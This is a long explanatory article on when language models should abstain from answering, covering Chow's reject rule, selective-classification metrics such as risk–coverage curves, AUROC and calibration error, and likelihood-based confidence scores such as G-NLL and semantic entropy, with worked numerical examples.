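# When should a language model abstain, and can its own likelihood decide?

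## Abstention, confidence and the trade-off between errors and answers

Abstention means withholding an answer that a system could have given. A language model can abstain by replying "I don't know", or a second program can withhold the model's reply. The idea is older than language models and goes back to machines that read printed characters. It matters more now because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and readers often cannot tell them apart. A system that withholds its doubtful answers makes fewer errors but answers fewer questions.

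To decide when to abstain, a system needs some measure of doubt, and a language model seems to have one already. It writes by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text, so each finished answer also has a probability. It is harder to say how well that probability can be used to decide when to answer, partly because a measure of doubt can be good in two different ways.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

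### Three reasons to withhold an answer

The model should abstain on the birthday question because it lacks the fact. Small changes to the question give other reasons to abstain. "When is Adam's birthday?" has no single answer until the user specifies which Adam. If someone asks for a private person's date of birth along with the other details a bank uses to verify identity over the phone, the model may be able to answer but should not.

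*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sorts the literature by whether it concerns the query, the model's knowledge or human values. In its formal scheme, the system's designer supplies three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response agree with human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all three are 1. For other cases, the designer chooses a function that combines the scores, and the result may be partial abstention, such as "I don't know" followed by a guess.

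Only the score for the model's knowledge measures confidence in the ordinary sense. Wen and colleagues point out that answerability and harm are difficult to express as confidence. For example, a model may assign 99% probability to the correct recipe for a poison. They use "refusal" for every kind of abstention. The narrower sense, declining because an answer would be harmful or against policy, is more useful because it distinguishes the poison recipe from the forgotten birthday. The measures defined below apply to cases like the birthday, where a right answer exists and the model may not give it.

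### Declining, and being held back

Systems abstain by two mechanisms. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them for what it calls a decision model, a language model rebuilt to choose from a list of options in a single step and give each option a probability. The first mechanism adds "I don't know" to the list, and training determines how readily the model picks it. The second leaves the list unchanged and compares the highest probability with a threshold set by whoever runs the system. If the probability is below the threshold, the case goes to a person or a stronger model, which is known as deferral. A hospital and a quiz app could run the same model with different thresholds. A system can also use both mechanisms, accepting "I don't know" whenever the model picks it and holding back any other answer that falls below the threshold.

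In a mixed design, the prompt states the confidence threshold and the model applies it. Kalai and colleagues propose this for benchmarks, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to do it, on the grounds that turning a confidence score into a decision requires an outside rule.

A model whose probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well may still almost never write "I don't know", because nobody trained it to. So an experiment on a model's tendency to abstain is poor evidence about its probabilities, and vice versa.

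### The probabilities a language model gives

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability that it gives to one token, given all the text before it, is the token likelihood. Suppose the model answers the birthday question with "15-06" and writes it as three tokens, "15", "-" and "06", with likelihoods of 0.20, 0.98 and 0.25. (The figures are invented.) The sequence likelihood is their product:

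0.20 × 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.049

The product, 0.049, is the probability that the model, sampling freely, would write exactly this string. Each further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long answers score low just because they are long. The usual correction is the length-normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the token likelihoods, which here is the cube root of 0.049, or about 0.37. This figure is no longer the probability of anything. The hyphen raises it because the requested format made the hyphen almost certain, but the hyphen carries no information about the birthday.

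It also matters which model the likelihoods come from. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a vast collection of documents. They then use preference tuning to make it produce responses that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Both methods change the token probabilities, so a finished chatbot's likelihoods differ from those of its base model.

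### What a wrong answer costs

When should a system answer? Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

which is more than zero exactly when p > L/(1 + L). If an error costs as much as a right answer earns, L is 1 and the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If an error costs nine times as much, the threshold is 9/10.

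The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and published the general form in 1970. Chow stated it in terms of losses instead of points. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the best strategy as picking the label with the smallest expected loss and abstaining when that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining. The points scheme gives the same rule, because an error scores 1 + L points less than a right answer and an abstention scores 1 point less. The system should therefore abstain when the chance of error is above 1/(1 + L), which is 10% for L = 9.

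Kalai and colleagues start from a confidence target t and derive the penalty for a wrong answer, L = t/(1 − t). A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2 by mistake) and 90% gives 9. Ordinary exam marking gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so both the penalty and the threshold are zero, and a guess always beats "I don't know". They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule on another scale. With threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so the average gain from answering is p − τ, where p is the probability that the answer is right. Over a whole test, the score per question equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ), where coverage is the share of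 questions that the system answers and selective risk is the error rate among those answers, so a system earns a positive score only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds τ.

Allahyar and colleagues report the accuracy of the larger GLiDE model, version 1.2, at six confidence thresholds, starting with no threshold, which lets us check Chow's rule on real data. When the model answers everything, 81.5% of its answers are right. Above a confidence of 0.5, it keeps 90.8% of its answers, and 86.2% of those are right; above 0.8, it keeps 67.9%, with 95.0% right; above 0.9, it keeps 56.0%, with 97.4% right. Scoring these figures with three penalties gives the following results.

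| Penalty L | Threshold L/(1 + L) | Points per 100 questions, answering all | Points per 100 questions, using the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 50.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −85.0 | 41.4 |

In each row, the threshold from the formula scores higher than the other five in the list. Abstaining barely raises the score when the penalty for an error is small, but it changes a large negative score into a positive one when the penalty is nine points. The rule suits this model unusually well, however, because the model's average confidence (82.6%) is close to its accuracy (81.5%). The two are further apart on some kinds of task, including knowledge questions.

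### What the rule requires of a score

Chow's rule takes p to be the true probability of a right answer, but a system has only an estimate of it. The estimate need only be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%, since the system answers in both cases. Errors that move cases across the threshold do harm, however. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data to correct for this.

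Often nobody can specify L, because a mistaken diagnosis and ten minutes of a doctor's time have no common unit. Franc and colleagues consider two other ways to state the aim. A designer can set a maximum error rate and maximize the number of answers within it, or set the share of questions the system must answer and minimize errors. The paper proves that these two problems and Chow's can all be solved by answering when the chance of error is below a cut-off that depends on the problem, abstaining when it is above, and, if necessary, choosing at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. A score therefore need not be a probability, as long as it ranks cases in the same order as their true chance of error.

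If the score is an accurate probability, the designer can set the cut-off from the relative harm of a wrong answer and an abstention, without any marked answers from the system. If the score only ranks cases well, the designer needs a set of questions with known answers, similar to those the system will meet, and picks the cut-off that does best on them. This choice is an estimate from limited data, but methods such as the one in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) can choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate within a stated limit with high probability.

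### Ten answers in order of confidence

The standard vocabulary for all this comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The function f gives an answer to every input x, and the selection function g gives the probability, usually 0 or 1, of letting that answer out. If ℓ measures the loss from an answer when the truth is Y, then

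coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / coverage

where E stands for the average over all inputs. When every error counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, these are just the share of cases that the system decides itself and the error rate among them. (For a safety filter the word "coverage" is slippery, because a filter that blocks a request has decided the case without answering it.)

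The table shows ten hypothetical answers, six right and four wrong, sorted by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system answers that question and all the questions above it.

| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 |
| 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 |
| 0.91 | right | 50% | 1/5 |
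| 0.75 | right | 60% | 1/6 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 |
| 0.65 | right | 80% | 2/8 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 4/10 |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. Risk starts at zero, jumps at the first error, falls to 1/6 at 60% coverage and ends at 40%, the error rate when every question is answered. A designer who can tolerate one error in five should therefore answer six questions rather than four.

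El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which points on such a plot a learner can reach, including the far end, where the risk must be zero. They assume that the data has no noise and that some rule classifies it perfectly. If the learner chooses among a finite number of candidate rules, it can guarantee zero risk and still answer a good share of cases by answering only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. If there are infinitely many candidates, as there are even for simple linear classifiers, a learner that guarantees zero risk must reject everything in some situations. They also remark that the best selection function in their setting does not come from a threshold on confidence, although most people use one. Language models work with data that is far from noise-free, so for them the result is mainly a warning that a guarantee of no errors may leave very few questions answered.

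#### The area under the curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the whole curve in one number, which makes it easier to compare two scores. It is the integral of selective risk over coverage from 0 to 1, and lower is better. On a finite test it is the mean of the risks at each step, which is 0.189 for the ten answers. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected error rate of a system whose target coverage is picked at random. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of chemical identification, notes that if a system rejects cases in arbitrary order, the expected risk is the same at every coverage. For these answers, that would give an area of 0.4. If all six right answers came first, the area would be 0.113, the lowest possible for these answers. The excess AURC is the actual area minus this minimum, or 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076.

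*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises the measure, arguing that selective risk is not suitable for adding up over thresholds, and that subtracting the ideal area does not remove the influence of overall accuracy as people had hoped. The measure also gives more weight to errors near the top of the list, because they count again at every later step. Among the ten answers, the wrong one in fourth place accounts for well over half of the total area, and the one in last place for about a twentieth. Whether that is a fault depends on the use, since confident errors matter most for a system that will only answer its most confident cases.

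#### Ranking

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) depends only on how the scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer scores higher in 20 of them and lower in the other four, the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. A score with no information about correctness has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

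*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one model's ROC curve lies above the other's throughout if and only if its risk–coverage curve is better throughout. When the curves cross, one model can have the better area under the ROC curve (AUROC) while the other has the better area under the risk–coverage curve. When the models differ in accuracy, the less accurate one can have the higher AUROC if its confidence scores better separate its errors from its correct answers.

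#### Calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level t, a fraction t of the answers it gives with confidence t are right. No test set has enough answers at each exact level, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the table, the top five answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.15. The bottom five have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.25. The ECE is therefore 0.20. This figure is rough because the groups are coarse, and grouping the answers differently would change it.

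Terven and colleagues also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The score improves when the confidence values become more accurate and also when they separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply, so a better score could come from either change.

These measures all depend on each question having a right answer. Benchmarks that include unanswerable or unsafe questions require other measures. Wen and colleagues list many, including the share of abstentions that were warranted and the share of answerable questions that the system declined to answer.

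### Calibration and ranking can come apart

If a model gives each of the same ten answers, six of them right, a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated because 60% of its answers are right. But its confidence is useless for selection, because no threshold can separate one answer from another. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) mention in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that, more generally, a model that predicts the average outcome for every input is calibrated. If the model instead gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.97 to each wrong one, it is highly overconfident in its wrong answers, yet a threshold of 0.98 lets through all six right answers and no wrong ones.

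The next table compares these two with the original scores and two corrected versions. One correction lowers the top five scores by 0.15 and the bottom five by 0.25, which keeps their order. The other replaces each score with the accuracy of its group, 0.8 or 0.4. The last two columns give the total points with a penalty of 9, first at the threshold of 0.9 from Chow's rule, then at the best threshold chosen after seeing the outcomes.

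| Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Points, threshold 0.9 | Points, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.189 | −5 | 3 |
| Lowered, order kept | 0 | 0.83 | 0.189 | 0 | 3 |
| Replaced by group accuracy | 0 | 0.71 | 0.271 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.97 if wrong | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.113 | −30 | 6 |

(Where scores tie, the AURC is the average over random orders.) The score that ranks perfectly performs worst when the threshold is calculated from the penalties, but best when it is chosen using data. Calibration protects the system from unexpected losses but does not make it useful. With these answers, none of the three calibrated scores loses a point, but all three lead the system to abstain on every question at the threshold of 0.9.

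*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the set of accepted answers at each coverage unchanged, and therefore the selective risk too. The second row is an example. The third row shows that a correction can do damage by giving several answers the same score, which discards the order among them. Rabanser and Papernot advise against this kind of coarse grouping for that reason.

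Temperature scaling, probably the most common correction, can slightly change the ranking of questions by confidence when there are more than two options. It divides the model's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities, by one fitted constant. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another has 0.51, 0.4898 and 0.0002. A temperature of 2 changes the leading probabilities to about 0.48 and 0.50, so the second question now ranks higher. In practice the effect seems to be small. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on three networks that sort small photographs into a hundred classes. It improved the ECE of each and left the excess AURC largely unchanged, while combining five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, reduced the excess most. The size of the effect may differ for language models, but the argument about order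 is arithmetic and applies to any score.

They also bound the gap between a real selective classifier and the ideal one by a sum of separate errors, which come from ambiguous questions, a model too weak to answer, a score that ranks cases in the wrong order, finite data, and changed conditions. Only the wrong ranking is a fault of the confidence score itself. A poor risk–coverage curve may therefore reflect a weak model more than a bad score, so comparing the curves of two models with different accuracy may not show which has the better score.

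A real experiment produced a case close to the constant score. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it and passing it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems. It could solve 81.8% of them, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. Its self-assessment was therefore almost exactly right on average, but only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, compared with the 81.8% it would have achieved by always choosing to solve.

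Calibration still matters. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will most likely prove correct, so a selective system designed only to avoid errors may give it. But a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might change the whole plan of care, so the probability itself has to be accurate.

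## What the probability of a sentence can and cannot measure

Sequence likelihood requires the least extra computation of any score a system could use to decide when to abstain, because the model already computes it while writing the answer. Researchers had used it as a baseline without a theory of why it should work. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, derive it from the mathematics of forecasting, and the steps of their derivation also indicate where the score can go wrong.

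### A derivation from scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast based on what happened. The rule is proper if forecasting the true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

Aichberger and colleagues treat a whole answer as the outcome. The language model in use writes an answer at random, following its own probabilities. Other models that would fit the same training data serve as forecasters, weighted by how plausible each is given that data, and each incurs a penalty on the answer. The average penalty is the total uncertainty. Adding and subtracting the penalty that the model in use incurs on its own answers splits the total in two:

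total uncertainty = the model's expected penalty on its own answers + the average extra penalty of the other plausible models

In the paper, the first term is aleatoric uncertainty, which measures how widely the model's answers spread. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which measures doubt about whether the model is the right one.

The formulas depend on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to the answer y. The first term is then the entropy,

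H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

summed over every answer the model could write. No computer can list them all, so systems estimate the entropy from several sampled answers.

Under the zero-one score, the penalty is 0 if the answer is the one with the highest probability in the forecast, and 1 if it is any other. The first term becomes

1 − p(y*)

where y* is the model's most probable answer, so one sequence is enough. Finding y* exactly would still take an enormous search. The paper therefore approximates it with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and names the resulting score G-NLL, the negative logarithm of the greedy answer's likelihood:

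G-NLL = −Σ log (probability of the most probable token at each step)

Ranking answers by G-NLL is the same as ranking them by the sequence likelihood of the greedy answer. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence. For example, if the most probable first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the greedy answer has probability 0.30, but a first token with probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9 give 0.36. In simulations with answers of two to four tokens and vocabularies of 20 or 100, greedy decoding found the most probable sequence in all but one setting.

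The paper also bounds how many random samples suffice to estimate −log p(y*) and the entropy. For a model that answers a question in four ways, with probabilities 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, 9 samples are enough to come within 0.1 of −log p(y*) with 95% certainty, and 290 are enough to estimate the entropy equally well. Both bounds are loose, but the entropy bound grows with the square of the range of the log-probabilities, and that range is far wider in a real model.

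1 − p(y*) is the probability that an answer sampled from the model differs from its top answer. It measures how consistently the model answers. It equals the probability that the top answer is wrong only if the truth has the same distribution as the model's answers and exactly one string counts as right.

#### The term that drops out

Aichberger and colleagues leave out epistemic uncertainty, as earlier work on entropy did, because it is an average over every plausible setting of billions of parameters. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "15 June" as someone's birthday and 0.05 to "3 July". (The figures in this example and the ones that follow are invented.) Half of the other plausible models have "15 June" as their top answer, and half have "3 July". The total uncertainty is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 0.525. Sequence likelihood captures only 0.10 of this, which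 is 1 − 0.90.

That loss is awkward because most confidence scores for language models are implicitly meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out. Some signs of ignorance remain, since a model that never learned a birthday will often spread its probability over many dates, and the first term includes that spread. The first term misses cases where one training run happened to produce a model confident in an answer that a model from another, equally good run would have rejected.

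### One meaning in several wordings

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.35), "It's Paris" (0.30), "The capital is Paris" (0.25) or "Lyon" (0.10). The most likely string has a probability of only 0.35, but the three that mean Paris total 0.90. Now suppose the same model answers a question about the capital of Australia with either "Sydney" (0.60) or "Canberra" (0.40). The wrong answer "Sydney" has a higher likelihood than the right answer "Paris", so any threshold low enough to accept "Paris" also accepts "Sydney".

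Changing the scoring rule does not help. The table gives four measures of doubt for the two questions, using natural logarithms.

| Measure of doubt | France (answer right) | Australia (answer wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − probability of top string | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Entropy over strings | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| 1 − probability of top meaning | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Both measures over strings put more doubt on the right answer, and both measures over meanings put more on the wrong one. The reason is that the likelihood of a string is a product of two factors:

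probability of the string = probability of its meaning × share of that meaning's probability that falls on this wording

For "Paris" this is 0.90 × 0.39, and for "Sydney" it is 0.60 × 1. The second factor has nothing to do with geography.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice tests, where a model may give much of its probability to "PC" when only "computer" is an option. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, describe string-based and meaning-based scores as calculations on the same tree, in which every branch is a possible next token. The scores differ in their objective, the paper's term for the rule that decides which outputs count as equivalent. Someone studying meaning would count "Edinburgh" and the misspelling "Edinborough" as one answer, while someone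 studying exact wording would count them as two. Whoever measures the uncertainty has to choose the rule, because the tree does not determine it.

### Length

A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a likelihood of 0.95, has a sequence likelihood of 0.36. A phrase of three tokens, each with a likelihood of 0.80, ranks higher because its sequence likelihood is 0.51. Normalising for length reverses the order, since the likelihoods become 0.95 for the sentence and 0.80 for the phrase.

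Which order is better depends on why the token likelihoods fall below 1. If they do so only because the model could have phrased the same answer differently, the product understates the model's confidence in the answer. But normalising can hide real doubt about the answer. If the token that carries the answer in a ten-token sentence has a likelihood of 0.5 and the other nine have 0.99 each, the product is 0.46, close to the answer token's 0.5, while the length-normalised likelihood is 0.92.

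In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) interpret length normalisation as an assumption that uncertainty does not, on average, depend on length. This is sometimes roughly true, but it is less plausible when the task is to match a short reference answer and a long reply is itself a sign of uncertainty.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) shows both biases in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on translation, summarisation and school mathematics problems. Doubt measured by raw sequence likelihood rose with output length, while doubt measured by length-normalised likelihood fell. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so both trends were spurious for that task. But longer solutions to the mathematics problems were more often wrong, so removing every effect of length would have discarded information about correctness.

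The correction fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the answer's length, then subtracts the prediction from the score. The remainder measures how unusual the score is for an answer of that length. This step needs no graded answers. If quality itself depends on length, a second line, fitted to graded answers, estimates that effect so that it can be added back.

### When the most probable sequence is a bad one

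The derivation of G-NLL refers to the most probable sequence, and for a long time nobody knew what that sequence looked like in a real model. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact but slow search to find the most probable translations in an English-to-German system. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the 2,169 sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens.

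Greedy decoding missed the most probable sequence for 73.6% of the sentences, yet its translations scored 29.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against 2.1 for exact search. Length normalisation stopped exact search from returning empty translations, but the translations with the highest normalised scores were still slightly worse than those from an ordinary approximate search without normalisation. Greedy decoding nearly always found the most probable sequence in the simulations with four-token answers, but the high miss rate here shows that this may not hold for longer outputs.

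Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model can have the same fault. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good translation is still the most probable output as long as the bad fraction is below one third. A scientific paper, however, might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each with a tiny probability. A bad output is then the most probable one unless the bad fraction is below about 8 in 10³⁰. Sampling would almost never produce that output, even though it is the most probable single string.

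They also searched LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, for its most probable reply to each of 1,000 instructions. That reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions tuned to follow instructions. These models are old and small. When the base model's most probable reply was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. For open-ended requests, a reply's likelihood is weak evidence of its quality.

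### Adding up the wordings

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings in the last row of the table above. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues take ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this in both directions, and a new answer need only match one member of a group to join it.
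3. Add up the probabilities in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute their entropy.

For the capital of France, the three wordings of the answer "Paris" form one group with a total probability of 0.90, and "Lyon" forms its own group with 0.10. The semantic entropy is −0.90 log 0.90 − 0.10 log 0.10, or 0.33, compared with 1.31 when the four strings are counted separately.

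A discrete variant counts the samples in each group instead of using their likelihoods. If nine samples out of ten say Paris, that group gets a probability of 0.9. This works even when a company does not disclose its model's token probabilities, and it avoids the length problem entirely. The standard version does not avoid it, because Farquhar and colleagues still length-normalise the likelihoods before adding them up, a practice they concede has little theoretical support.

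The result depends heavily on how the program groups the answers. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the model's answers by hand, their automatic judge was correct about 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the grouping failed. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model gave 1 October 1998 in some samples and only 1998 in one. The program put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful. In another context, the difference between a full date and a year alone might matter.

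Longer texts need extra steps, since two accurate biographies of the same person can mention different things. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sample new answers to those questions and average the semantic entropy across the questions for each claim.

#### Entropy or the top meaning?

Entropy is calculated for a question as a whole, but Chow's rule needs the probability that one particular answer is right. The two measures can rank questions differently. Suppose a model splits its probability equally between two meanings on one question, and on another gives 0.60 to one meaning and 0.10 to each of four others. The first question has the lower entropy, 0.69 against 1.23, but the top answer to the second is more probable, 0.60 against 0.50. If the probabilities are accurate, a system that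 can answer only one of the two should choose the second.

Semantic confidence, the total probability of all wordings that share the most likely meaning, is therefore the better quantity for abstention. Aichberger and colleagues obtain it by applying the zero-one score to meanings instead of strings. They leave it for later work because estimating it takes many samples, which removes G-NLL's computational advantage. Whether it can be estimated with less computation is an open question.

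### Weighting the words that matter

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, score a single answer but change how much weight each token gets. In their example, the question is what Neil Armstrong did on 20 July 1969, and the reply repeats the date, mentions Buzz Aldrin and says that the two landed on the Moon. Only the last part bears on whether the reply is right, but ordinary sequence likelihood weights every token equally.

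To find the relevant tokens they use attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the computation at the current one. They show the model the question and its own answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. They ignore the verdict. Instead they record how much attention the last token of this prompt pays to each token of the answer, and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1. The score is

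Σ wᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the likelihood of token i when the model first wrote it, and wᵢ is its weight. With equal weights, this is the logarithm of the length-normalised likelihood.

Many heads attend to grammar or other matters, and LLaMA2-13B, one of the models in the study, has 1,600 heads in total. So Lin and colleagues compute a score with each head on 1,000 questions with known answers and keep the ten heads whose scores best separate right answers from wrong ones. They then average the weights from these ten heads to get the final weights.

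In the ten-token sentence with one doubtful token, suppose the doubtful token gets a weight of 0.8 and the others share 0.2. The weighted score then corresponds to a likelihood of 0.57, close to the doubtful token's probability of 0.5, whereas plain normalisation gives 0.92. On three sets of questions, the weighting method ranked answers better than either ordinary version of sequence likelihood.

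Weighting only partly solves the problem of wordings. In "It's Paris", the model chooses the phrasing at "It's" and the city at "Paris". The model in the example is certain of Paris once it has written "It's", so a score that gives most of the weight to the city recovers that certainty. In the bare answer "Paris", a single token carries both choices. Its likelihood is 0.35 because other phrasings took most of the remaining probability, and weighting a single token cannot correct for that. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and its authors acknowledge that the chosen heads sometimes favour words that a person would not consider important.

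### Errors that survive the repairs

Suppose Sydney appeared as the capital of Australia so often in the model's training data that the model gives "Sydney" 0.95 and "Canberra" 0.05. The semantic entropy is 0.20, lower than the 0.33 for the correct answer about France. Lin and colleagues point out that a string's probability strictly concerns whether it follows the question "according to the training data". A widely repeated falsehood can therefore have a high probability, and regrouping or reweighting the model's own probabilities will not show that it is false.

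Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The researchers exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception.

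Semantic entropy can also be high when a question has several right answers and the model knows them all. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of where a model's uncertainty comes from, includes the question "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". A model that knows both factions may give each a probability of 0.5. The semantic entropy is then 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 for the original question about Australia, so a system that abstains when entropy is high would withhold a correct answer here before it withheld the wrong answer about Australia. Grouping answers by meaning does not help, because the two factions are different answers.

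The study built 539 sets of three related questions, one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. The models looked less certain than they should on questions with several right answers, and more certain than they should on vague ones. All sixteen scores tested, including semantic entropy and sequence likelihood, ranked answers less well when either of the last two kinds of question was present.

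### When the likelihood of a string is good enough

Defenders of sequence likelihood can reply that most of these difficulties come from long, free-form answers. When a prompt asks for a short phrase, there are fewer ways to word the answer, and its length varies less. Aichberger and colleagues found G-NLL especially strong on such answers, and suggest that it captures the part of the text that contains the fact. Sampling ten answers and grouping them also introduces errors, and may not be worthwhile if nearly every sample is the same word.

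Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) state part of this argument precisely for multiple-choice questions in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. Competing wordings cannot change the top answer if the probability left for strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose a model gives 0.55 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 to "puddle", the only two options. That leaves 0.10 for all other strings, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45.

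Listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples made the leftover very small. On all three datasets, competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of the choices of models tuned to follow instructions. (The same change made some base models less accurate, so a tidy distribution is no proof of a good answer.)

The bound concerns which option wins, but the same arithmetic applies to abstention. The probability of the meaning "whirlpool bath" must lie between 0.55 and 0.65, so the string's likelihood is off by at most 0.10. When two questions are compared, the answer with the higher string likelihood also has the more probable meaning whenever the gap is larger than the leftover probability on the other question. A designer can check this without answers marked as right or wrong. The check fails for free-form text, which has no list of options, so everything outside the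 top string is leftover.

A cut-off fitted to questions with known answers only requires that answers be ranked correctly. The chosen wording can therefore hold much less than all of an answer's probability, provided that its share is about the same for every question. If every answer, right or wrong, lost 60% of its probability to other phrasings, the ranking would not change. It is reasonable to expect similar shares when all answers are names or dates in one format, but not when some are single words and others are paragraphs. If the system instead calculates the cut-off from how harmful an error would be, the share must be close to 1, or the system will withhold answers that it should give.

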